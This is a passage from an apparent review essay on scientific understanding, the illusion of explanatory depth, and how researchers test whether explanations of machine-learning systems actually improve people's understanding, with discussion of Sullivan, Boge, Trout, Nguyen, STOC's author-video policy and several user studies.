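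Michael Strevens replies that understanding can still require truth, because an idealisation misdescribes only factors that make no difference to what the scientist is explaining. Setting the molecules' size to zero conveys the truth that their size hardly matters in a thin gas. Kareem Khalifa measures understanding by how close a person's grasp comes to scientific knowledge of the explanation. On that measure, the idealised law can provide some understanding, but someone who also knows why it works and where it fails has more.

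De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is that the theory is intelligible, not that it is true, so fictional models can provide it too.

Elgin and Khalifa differ most over whether replacing an idealisation with the truth would always improve understanding. Judging by the gas law, it need not, if the replacement is too complicated to use. But anyone who relies on the law has to know its limits. At very high pressures the molecules' own size matters, and halving the volume more than doubles the pressure. Someone who doesn't know this will give wrong answers there. Creel's dissertation similarly argued that explanations of neural networks should include why the omitted parts are irrelevant. The dispute has also reached AI. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher defends post hoc explanations by comparing them to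 idealisations.

### Understanding a model and understanding what it models

John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, which is whatever represents the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a driver who looks at the fuel gauge, the vehicle, to learn about the fuel, the object. A mechanic can know exactly how the gauge works without knowing how much fuel is in the tank.

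Ylikoski suspects that scientists sometimes confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it describes. A difficult theory takes years to learn, and many of the things it describes are hard to study without it, so a scientist may mistake command of the theory for understanding of the world. People can also understand theories they believe are false. They show that they understand a phenomenon by predicting it correctly, intervening in it successfully and answering questions about why it occurs.

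Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they do not understand well. Her first example is Schelling's chessboard model of segregation. Nobody needs to follow a particular piece's moves, or know which programming language the modeller used, to see how mild preferences could produce segregation. The model does not establish that they did so in any actual city. That required evidence about why people move house, and researchers collected some only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

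She compares three neural networks that she considers about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong. However, the network is unreliable on darker skin because its builders trained it mainly on pictures of white skin.

Another model, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its builders trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, and it was more accurate than competing models. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The builders suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not help predict who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order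 tests rather than the development of disease.

The link between a model and the theory it is meant to support is weakest for a network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its builders thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and face shape. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy gave little support to the theory.

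These cases strongly suggest that the evidence linking a model to the world matters, but they are weaker evidence that opacity is harmless. All three networks are about equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show what scientists would gain from a less opaque one. Gathering evidence about the link also depends partly on knowledge of the model. Critics of the dating-site study had to know that the network used grooming before they could object to it. Sullivan allows for some of this. She thinks researchers need a general idea of how a network works, and that they can get one from maps of the parts of an image that most affected its output. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when a wrong conclusion would do more harm, scientists need both more transparency and stronger outside evidence.

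Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the immediate aim of an explanation from its ultimate aim. The immediate aim is to understand some aspect of the model. In science, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon. In medical practice, it may be to save lives, and an explanation may help only by making patients willing to accept a reliable method. Boge cites a conference at which speakers asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody could explain. All but one person chose the human.

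Boge describes three ways in which scientists might use a successful network to understand the phenomenon. They might find out how the network makes its predictions and adopt the method themselves. They might identify the variables it uses and build a separate, readable model that matches its predictions. Some physicists have done this, though so far on data they already understood well. Or they might learn directly from the network's outputs, as Sullivan proposes.

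Boge expects the direct way to yield much weaker understanding. Unlike a simulation, whose parts stand for parts of the world, a neural network initially represents only an overall connection between data and outputs. He agrees with critics who think Sullivan is right only about a loose kind of understanding, which need not include an explanation. A doctor might learn from Deep Patient that two conditions tend to occur together without knowing why.

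### A printout of the weights

Creel's example of a person who has all of a network's weights is a good test of these accounts. Suppose the lender's network has ten million weights and uses each one once per decision. Someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need almost four months to calculate the result for one applicant. They could also calculate what the result would have been with $5,000 less debt, but that would take another four months.

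This person could not explain the pattern of answers, which Ylikoski requires in addition to correct prediction. They also fail de Regt's test, because they cannot recognise any consequence of the network without doing the exact calculation. Every answer they gave would be correct, so they would seem to understand the network completely if judged by prediction alone. De Regt's test is therefore a clearer way to identify the problem here than counting correct predictions.

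A computer would do the arithmetic in a fraction of a second. This wouldn't help much if the person only read off each result, but they could now try thousands of variations and look for patterns. These experiments might give them some understanding of the system, for example that debt stops mattering once an applicant has lived at the same address for ten years. Stuart points out that having more details doesn't mean understanding more, "just as standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history".

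### Predicting by rote

Suppose a clerk memorises the outputs of the single unit that computes max(0, *r* − *d*) from residence *r* and debt *d*. He learns all 100 results for whole-number values of *r* and *d* from 0 to 9, but nobody tells him the rule. He can still answer many questions about what would happen if the inputs were different. For an applicant with *r* = 2 and *d* = 5, he knows that the output is 0 and that it would rise to 1 if the debt fell to 1.

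He cannot give the output for *r* = 12 and *d* = 4, though anyone who knew the rule would answer 8. He also cannot say what would happen if an engineer doubled the weight on debt. The output for *r* = 5 and *d* = 2 would fall from 3 to 1, but his table describes only the original unit.

By Ylikoski's measures, the clerk who has only memorised the table has a little understanding, with a narrow range and no ability to explain. This seems better than setting a sharp boundary, because a clerk could notice only gradually that the output is the difference between the two numbers. Knowing the table or the rule would not teach either clerk anything about lending, and they might not even know that *r* and *d* stand for residence and debt.

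### Proofs that nobody can explain

In mathematics, people can have complete access to a proof and complete certainty that it is correct without understanding it. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. If it accepts the whole proof, the theorem is true, and anyone can inspect any line. But when an AI system has written the proof, perhaps no one can explain why the theorem is true.

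A reader can verify a proof without understanding why its result is true. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One can prove this for every *n* in two easily verified steps, by checking that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². A reader could accept both steps and still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares.

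The connection is clearer with dots. Three rows of three dots make a square, and an L-shaped border of seven more turns it into four rows of four. Each border needs two more dots than the last, so the borders run through the odd numbers. Someone who sees this can also work out what happens with even numbers. Each border then has one extra dot, so the result is a rectangle one dot longer than it is wide. For example, 2 + 4 + 6 = 3 × 4.

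In mathematics, questions about what would happen if things were different need some adjustment, because mathematical facts, such as seven being odd, can't be changed. One can still ask which assumptions a theorem needs and whether something similar holds for other objects. A mathematician can delete an assumption from a machine-checked proof and see which step fails. This shows that the proof used the assumption, but the theorem might still be true without it.

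The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI tools. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, these tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors would probably be unable to explain their results well or identify the natural next questions. The committee wants researchers to learn from one another at the conference, and talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers would not help.

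Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on why the problem matters, the key ideas of the proof, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear in the video and give the talk. The paper must be complete without the video, including its proofs. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

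Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, at first because of the pandemic. Their purpose now includes giving reviewers evidence that the authors understand their work. The committee was also worried about the number of submissions. It received about 800 for each of the two previous conferences, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

The rule applies to every paper, whether or not a computer has checked the proof, and it separates an author's understanding from the correctness of the result. A video is an imperfect way to assess that understanding, because an author could rehearse an AI-written explanation and reviewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask what would happen under a weaker assumption. The committee calls the new policies experiments.

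### What access supplies

Access still helps someone looking for an explanation. If an engineer suspects that the lender's network ignores debt for long-term residents, a colleague with the weights can test this by varying the debt, or can alter part of the network and observe the effect. But the weights do not contain the engineer's idea, or evidence about whether long-term residents with large debts repay their loans.

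An idea simple enough for people to use may also not exist. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, computer scientist Paul Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He argued from the history of mathematics that people might be able to find such explanations efficiently, though his work on actual systems is preliminary and limited to simple ones. Even if the conjecture is true, a person with a complete printout or a fully checked proof would still have to find the explanation.

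## The feeling of understanding and how it misleads

People usually stop looking for an explanation when they feel they have found one. The feeling can be a sudden "aha" or a quiet confidence that nothing puzzling remains, and people can have it even when the explanation doesn't work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s, when someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but gave a faulty reason for it.

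One gambler needed at least one six from six dice, and a second needed at least two sixes from twelve. Newton reasoned that the first had the better chance because he wins whenever a six appears, while the second may throw a six and still win nothing. This sounds convincing, and the first gambler does have the better chance with fair dice, about 67% against 62%. But if the dice are loaded so that each shows a six a quarter of the time, Newton's reason still applies word for word, yet the chances become 82% and 84%. Anyone who relied on it with these dice would feel that they understood the wagers and would pick the wrong one.

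### Trout on the sense of understanding

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. A mechanic can correctly explain a familiar fault without any sense of insight, so the feeling is not necessary, and Newton's dice show why it is not sufficient. Trout holds that scientists and laypeople nevertheless treat the feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct, and that it affects which explanations they accept.

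Trout attributes the feeling of understanding partly to two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Overconfident people might be 90% sure of each of their answers to a quiz but get only 70% right. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one would have expected it. A loan applicant whose rejection letter cites her debt may feel that this reason was obvious, although her length of residence might have seemed just as obvious if the letter had cited that instead.

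Trout holds that the feeling of understanding is a valid cue to genuine understanding only when the explanation is accurate. This is little help to someone who uses the feeling to decide whether the explanation is accurate.

Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is unreliable but criticises Trout's evidence. Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations and relied on a general bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists had challenged on theoretical and methodological grounds. If those critics are right, his argument loses much of its support. Ylikoski also objects that Trout would have us give up the notion of understanding altogether, though Trout still refers to "genuine understanding" in his abstract. For better evidence, Ylikoski turns to experiments that test explanations directly.

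### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices on a seven-point scale, then to explain some of them. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the instructions first taught participants the scale by describing what a person with a low, middling or high understanding of a crossbow could explain.

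According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After each stage, they rated again how much they had known at the start. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly across several studies, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

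Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or no drop in people's ratings of their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. This matters for the dispute about Trout because a general tendency to overrate oneself should have affected all of these. Later researchers found the illusion in children, and in adults' beliefs about political policies, economic issues and mental disorders.

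Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. One is that people may mistake what they can see in a device for what they remember about it. Someone holding a zipper can watch the slider push the teeth together, and may not notice how much less they could explain without looking at it. Another is that people may confuse levels of explanation. A driver who learns that the brakes slow the car feels a sudden insight, and may assume that they also know what the brake lines and pads do.

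The other two causes concern the lack of feedback. People seldom know in advance what a complete explanation of a device would look like, so they can't tell how far short their own explanation falls. They also rarely have to explain devices, so they have few past failures to learn from.

These causes are largely absent for facts and procedures. The capital of Peru either comes to mind or it doesn't. Someone who has cooked pasta many times knows what the finished dish should be like and remembers whether earlier attempts worked.

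### What the falling ratings measure

The first rating may be high partly because people answer an easier question than the one the experimenter meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses short-range radio waves. A participant who took the question this way could truthfully claim to understand the speaker, then lower the rating on learning that the experimenter meant the mechanism. Training participants with the crossbow example should have made this misreading less likely, but may not have prevented it. The confusion may be more common outside the laboratory, where people get no such training.

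Wilson considers whether the drop is only regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a test. This could explain why some very high ratings fell. It explains less well a fall in the average for items the experimenter chose in advance, because random errors should have made some first ratings too low, and those should have risen.

Ratings also fall for things that people have not explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023), participants explained one item and then rated six. Ratings fell even for phenomena unrelated to the one explained. Wilson had people explain six devices and re-rate those along with six similar ones, and the ratings of the unexplained devices fell even further. In some of Meyers and colleagues' experiments, a comparison group only copied out an explanation, and their ratings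 fell too, though by less.

So the drop can't come only from people noticing gaps in their account of a zipper. Perhaps they sensibly infer that if they couldn't explain a zipper, they probably couldn't explain a lock. Or perhaps the exercise just makes them more modest. Either way, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how little someone knew about one device, which the diagnostic question tests more directly.

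Some psychologists propose that the first ratings are also high because people fail to separate what they know from what others know. Participants in a study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb claimed to understand made-up phenomena better if they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to obtain. Wilson notes that most people know humans need oxygen, but only a small fraction can say why. Shiffrin, Keil and colleagues expect such illusions to grow as search engines and AI systems make other people's knowledge easier to obtain.

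### Scientists as explainers

Rozenblit and Keil studied ordinary people's knowledge of everyday things, but Ylikoski argues that scientists are probably prone to the same illusion, because they have the same kind of minds and often work in harder conditions. Scientists at the edge of a field have no expert explanation to check their own against, as a participant explaining a zipper eventually does. They also rely on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they cannot experience themselves and are seldom competent to test. Those colleagues have reasons to sound as if they understand more than they do.

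Journals do little to correct this. They give detailed rules for presenting methods and data but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section.

Ylikoski suggests several mistakes that could sustain the illusion of understanding. Scientists may assume they understand familiar things because only surprising things seem to need explaining. They may collect facts about an event's causes without saying which question those facts answer. They may also confuse how much a hypothesis would explain with how strong the evidence for it is, and think it provides understanding because they are sure it is true. He presents these as testable hypotheses and admits he found little research on them.

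He recommends making explanations more explicit, for instance by writing them out as deductive arguments or by stating a contrast. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" is vague, and a wrong answer would be easier to notice if the question were "Why did the bank refuse her and accept her neighbour, who has the same income?" The choice of contrast matters because, as with the lender's letter, a different comparison group could put a different reason first.

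Mathematical models can strengthen the illusion, according to Shiffrin and colleagues, because people take accurate prediction as a sign that they know the cause. They cite models of aircraft wings, which work well even though some of the scientists who develop them admit that they cannot explain the models. A plausible cause can also stop people from considering others. For example, someone who reads that drug addiction is correlated with low body weight may conclude that addicts eat badly, then find this explanation less convincing after learning that both addiction and low body weight are strongly correlated with socioeconomic status.

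The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Shiffrin and colleagues draw on their work when discussing large simulations and language models. They attribute the illusion partly to mistaking prediction for understanding and partly to trust in authorities who use these tools successfully. In the second case, a scientist who has never examined the tool may still feel that someone reputable must understand it.

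Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that scientists generally suffer from illusions just because their explanations are incomplete. All scientific explanations are incomplete, and a scientist who treats an explanation as provisional is aware of its limits. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, and formal models, which Shiffrin and colleagues think can deepen the illusion. Both views of formal models may be right, because a precise model can expose a mistaken idea if scientists test it where the idea might fail, but a model that has only fitted familiar data gives its users confidence without that test.

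### Clarity as a signal to stop

People sometimes feel that they understand things when they don't, yet they still rely on the feeling. *The seductions of clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) argues that they do so because nobody has time to investigate every question to the end, so they need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that confusion prompts them to continue and a sense of clarity prompts them to stop.

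This habit is useful, but it leaves people open to manipulation. Someone who wants others to accept a bad theory only has to make it feel clear early enough that nobody investigates it fully. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where façades are enough as long as they discourage visitors from going inside.

To imitate understanding, a manipulator has to reproduce the feeling of it. Part of that feeling is the pleasure of seeing how scattered facts fit together. Another part is the ease with which a person can sort new cases, produce explanations and pass them on. Conspiracy theories offer both. A follower who believes that the press is corrupt can explain any hostile report at once, and may even count it as confirmation. A manipulator has an advantage over an honest researcher, who needs ideas that fit the facts and can't choose them simply because they are easy to use.

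Nguyen's other main example involves no manipulator. At a university where he once worked, departments had to enter students' test scores into a database that linked the scores to official learning outcomes. A good result on a multiple-choice test automatically counted as evidence that the course, the department and finally the university were achieving their aims. Staff could quickly produce justifications they knew administrators would accept, without asking whether the scores reflected a good education.

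A feature attribution such as −12 for residence and −7 for debt could have a similar effect. A loan officer can rank the scores, average them over a thousand applicants and chart them. This feels like insight into the lending model, even though the officer can do it all without finding out what the scores measure.

Nguyen advises people to become suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, much as many have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. But good explanations can also be delightful. For example, arranging dots in nested L-shaped borders correctly explains why consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square, and makes it suddenly obvious. Suspicion is useful if it leads someone to test a clear explanation, but the clarity of an explanation is not evidence that it is wrong.

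Nguyen presents the link between clarity and stopping inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) makes the stronger claim that, in some cases, when something seems clearly true, that experience may compel a person to believe it despite counterevidence.

### In defence of the feeling

Linda Zagzebski held that people always know when they understand something. Rozenblit and Keil's results make this hard to accept, and the philosopher Stephen Grimm has defended Trout against her view. But Grimm still treats the sense of understanding as a useful, though fallible, cue.

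Keil himself suggested that the feeling of understanding helps people manage their learning, by giving them the confidence to try things when they have it and a reason to hold back when they don't. The feeling can also be a reward. Ylikoski, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton among others, notes that satisfying curiosity is highly pleasurable, which gives people a motive to do science.

Trout thinks scientists should judge explanations by prediction and testing instead. Nguyen replies that this may suit communities that can spend generations on a problem, but individuals have to make decisions by the end of the day. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient cannot run a study of the diagnostic system. She needs some way to decide which results to check again, and she can reasonably start with the ones that puzzle her.

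Peter Lipton also distinguished how likely an explanation is from how lovely it is, meaning how much understanding it would provide if it were true. Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation often think that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. If they are right, an explanation that seems illuminating has something in its favour before anyone tests it. It would still need testing, because a lovely explanation can be wrong, as Newton's reason about the dice was.

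De Regt offers a different defence. Intelligibility in his sense is more than a feeling, because a scientist can try to use a theory and fail. De Regt can therefore accept much of what Trout says about the feeling and still think it matters whether a theory is intelligible to its users.

It is unclear whether people can learn to have the feeling of understanding at the right times. Ylikoski doubted it in 2009 because studies of reading had found that people don't easily learn to judge their own comprehension. Wilson describes a more hopeful result from 2019, in which people who received feedback on how well their self-ratings matched their performance became better at judging themselves, on both familiar and new tasks, than people who were told only how well they had performed. People who use an AI system's explanations seldom get either kind of feedback.

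### From explanations to false understanding

These ideas can be combined into an argument about explanations of computational systems, though Creel does not make it herself. Her distinctions describe what a person may wrongly assume they know, and Trout, Keil and Nguyen help to explain why the person would not notice the mistake.

1. When people feel that they understand a system, they tend to stop investigating it.
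2. Explanations can produce this feeling by being simple, fluent or familiar, and an explanation can have these qualities whether or not it is faithful.
3. People who receive an explanation can seldom check it against the system.
4. Explanations can therefore leave people feeling that they understand a system when they do not.

Shiffrin and colleagues think that there is "surely" a tendency to stop searching once somebody has provided an explanation, and that it is stronger when the explanation matches a person's first intuition. One objection is that insight often makes people more curious. A physicist who sees how a result works may spend the next year extending it. People may also keep investigating when a mistake would have serious consequences. An experiment could test the claim by giving two groups the same information about a system, worded clearly for one and awkwardly for the other.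 If the group given the clear wording asked fewer questions or opened fewer records, even when errors cost them money, the claim would be much better supported.

The claim that simplicity, fluency and familiarity produce a feeling of understanding has good support. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a "folk understanding bias", in which simplistic explanations lead people to think they understand complex things. Nguyen reports studies in which people were more likely to believe a statement if it was familiar or in a more legible font. It is less clear that these qualities are independent of the truth. People often find an idea easy to think about because they have experience with it, and Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis that fluency is a good guide to truth when true statements outnumber false ones.

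How reliably ease of reading indicates truth depends on how many of the statements a person meets are true. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 out of 100 are true, and that 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones are easy to read. Then 42 true statements and 12 false ones are easy to read, so a statement that reads easily has a 78% chance of being true. If only 30 of the 100 were true, the chance would be 39%, and someone who believed whatever read easily would be wrong more often than right.

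Now suppose that a program words every explanation equally well. All 100 are easy to read and 70 are true, but the reader can't tell from the wording which ones are true. Many explanation methods come close to this, because the same software formats every list of symptoms or writes every paragraph. Researchers could test how close a method comes by measuring the faithfulness of a large set of its explanations and asking other people to rate how clear they seem. If the clearer ones were reliably more faithful, the objection would succeed for that method.

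A plausible explanation can be just as misleading as a well-worded one. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of a proposal to dispose of nuclear waste by sending it into the sun. Sending the waste out of the solar system would be far easier, although the sun's enormous gravity makes it seem that a rocket would only have to let the waste fall. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second. The rocket would have to cancel nearly all of that speed for the waste to fall in, but would need to add only about 12 kilometres a second for it to escape the sun.

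People often see how things turn out, which can help them check what they think they understand. Nguyen observes that engineers soon learn that their theory of bridges is wrong if the bridges keep falling down. A doctor may likewise discover that a patient did not have the flu a network diagnosed. But this tests only the diagnosis, and she may never learn whether the network relied on the symptoms listed in its explanation. The diagnosis can be right even if that list is wrong. A bank can check even less, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

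Some recipients can do more to test an explanation, such as an engineer who can rerun the lender's model with a different debt. Researchers could measure how often ordinary users catch bad explanations by secretly replacing some explanations with ones for a different case and counting how many people notice, with and without the chance to try out the system.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish how common false understanding is. An explanation might raise a person's confidence and understanding by the same amount, in which case it hasn't misled them. It might also lower their confidence, as the expert's account of a zipper did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to record both how well people think they understand a system and what they can correctly predict about it, then compare the results with those of people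 who received no explanation.

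## How to test whether a person understands a system

Researchers can easily record how well people think they understand a system by asking them to rate their understanding on a scale. To measure how well people actually understand it, researchers have to set tasks, and different tasks test different abilities. For example, someone who has read explanations of a lender's network might correctly predict which applicants it will refuse but have no idea what those applicants should change to be approved.

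*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of evaluation for explanations, which researchers still use. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so laypeople can take part and the study costs less. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces participants with a formula that scores the explanations, for instance by counting the features each one lists.

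Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such formulas were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. They also held that a researcher's claim should match the type of evaluation. Someone who has measured only the length of an explanation can claim that it is short, but not that doctors understand it. Tests of faithfulness can't support that claim either, because they evaluate the explanation rather than its reader.

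### Predicting the output

One human-grounded test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. If the lender's network approves an applicant who will never repay, the correct prediction is "approve".

People can do well on this test without understanding the model. Many models usually behave sensibly, so a person can predict them by asking what a sensible lender would do. The explanation may also reveal the answer. If it lists −12 for residence, −7 for debt and +4 for income, a person can predict a refusal just by adding the numbers. If the network refuses 70% of applicants, someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 70% of the time.

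In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test that blocks these shortcuts. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B, among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly mattered, and for some groups the researchers moved the highlight off target by a set amount. Even an accurate heatmap did not reveal the class, so people had to look at the shape of the line. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 more without it. Half the lines belonged to each class, so guessing would average 50% correct.

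### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, a person has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this test alongside forward simulation. Counterfactual simulation is the closest of these tests to Woodward's account of explanation.

People can often guess which direction of change would help a loan applicant, such as less debt, without understanding the lending model. A person who suggests clearing the debt and tripling the income will probably be right. Researchers can make the test harder by asking for the smallest change that would get the loan approved, or by specifying a change and asking for the result. To identify people who assume that longer residence always helps, they should include changes that make no difference, such as an extra year of residence for an applicant whose debt is too large for it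 to count.

If the explanation was itself a counterfactual, such as "with $3,000 less debt, you would have received the loan", the test has to use other applicants. Otherwise people can pass the test just by remembering the explanation.

### Finding the model's errors

Researchers can also include cases that the model gets wrong and see whether people notice. Spotting errors matters in practice, but it depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. An experienced cardiologist may spot a wrong diagnosis without knowing anything about the network that made it, while someone who understands the network perfectly may miss the error because they know little about hearts.

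Someone who rejects every output will catch every error, so researchers also have to count how often people reject correct outputs. Even then, before concluding that a person understands the model, researchers need to find out why that person rejected an output, or whether the person can predict similar errors.

### Stating the rule

Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 51 who saw fully accurate heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly. Twelve of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Like Stuart's radiologist, some of the other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them.

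People can also state a rule without being able to use it. In the group whose heatmaps covered 85% of the relevant region, 17 people named the correct pattern, but nine of them scored below 16. The researchers note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct without showing full understanding. Scoring free text also takes judgement. Two coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before discussing the rest. Asking each person to apply their stated rule to a new case would help.

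### Asking people to rate themselves

A person can rate their understanding highly without knowing anything about the system, so self-report measures the feeling of understanding. Baer and colleagues had people rate five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). A researcher who saw only how consistent the ratings were might think the questionnaire measured understanding well.

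The ratings carried some information, since they correlated with accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43 among people with fully accurate heatmaps. But someone who doesn't know whether the heatmaps are accurate can't tell how much weight to give the ratings.

### Why predictions and ratings may not carry over to real decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether simplified tasks and ratings predict how well people make decisions with an AI's help. They used 24 pictures of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right about 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

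In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI's explanations showed examples or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed examples. In the second, people judged the food themselves. Of the 65 who received both recommendations and explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredients. A designer relying on the prediction scores or on the preferences from the second experiment would have had no reason to choose the examples.

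The researchers attribute this mainly to attention. People who have to predict the AI's answer from an explanation must study the explanation, but people making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. The first group found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples. The researchers suspect that people in the second experiment avoided that effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps thought it more competent because its explanations were harder to follow. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them pay attention, but the sample is too small to establish this.

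Prediction was still a partial guide to decisions, since overall accuracy was about the same for both types of explanation in both experiments. The difference in the second experiment appeared only when the AI was wrong. People in the first experiment were also told the true fat content, so the tasks differed in more than the attention they required. The results give good reason not to assume that prediction scores carry over to decisions, but they do not show that prediction is a bad test of understanding, because a person can understand a system well and still make poor decisions with it.

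Good decisions do not prove understanding either. People who received recommendations with explanations judged 74% of the plates correctly, compared with 68% for those who received only recommendations. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading any explanation would have scored about 75%.

### The measures researchers use

Several reviews published in 2025 suggest that direct tests of understanding are uncommon. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified only 128 papers that tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers they found on explainable AI. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found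 one in five included an evaluation with users. Many of the 128 papers asked people little more than whether they thought the output was explainable.

Researchers who study users often rely on users' own reports of how well they understand a system. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies. Of the 33 that evaluated understanding, 17 measured it only by self-report, and just two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked.

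*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) counted 126 measurements in 100 articles. Usefulness appeared 14 times, satisfaction ten times and simulatability only twice. Its example of a simulatability measure asks people whether they believe they could give an explanation similar to the system's, which rates their confidence without requiring them to give the explanation.

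Both reviews cover work published by early or mid 2024, and practice may have changed since. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or self-reported understanding and trust. Forward simulation is still in use in 2026, as *Rules or Weights?* and the experiment with wavy lines show, but there is no agreed standard.

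### Designing a sound experiment

To find out whether explanations improve understanding, researchers should randomly assign some people to receive no explanation. Baer and colleagues gave everyone a heatmap, so when people with badly misplaced heatmaps scored close to chance, the researchers could not tell whether the heatmaps had distracted them or just lacked useful information.

Another group should receive explanations that look real but contain no new information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, call these "placebic" explanations. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the correct answer. One group received no explanation, and another received a placebic one, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the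 long run. A third group received a reason it could apply to other problems, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

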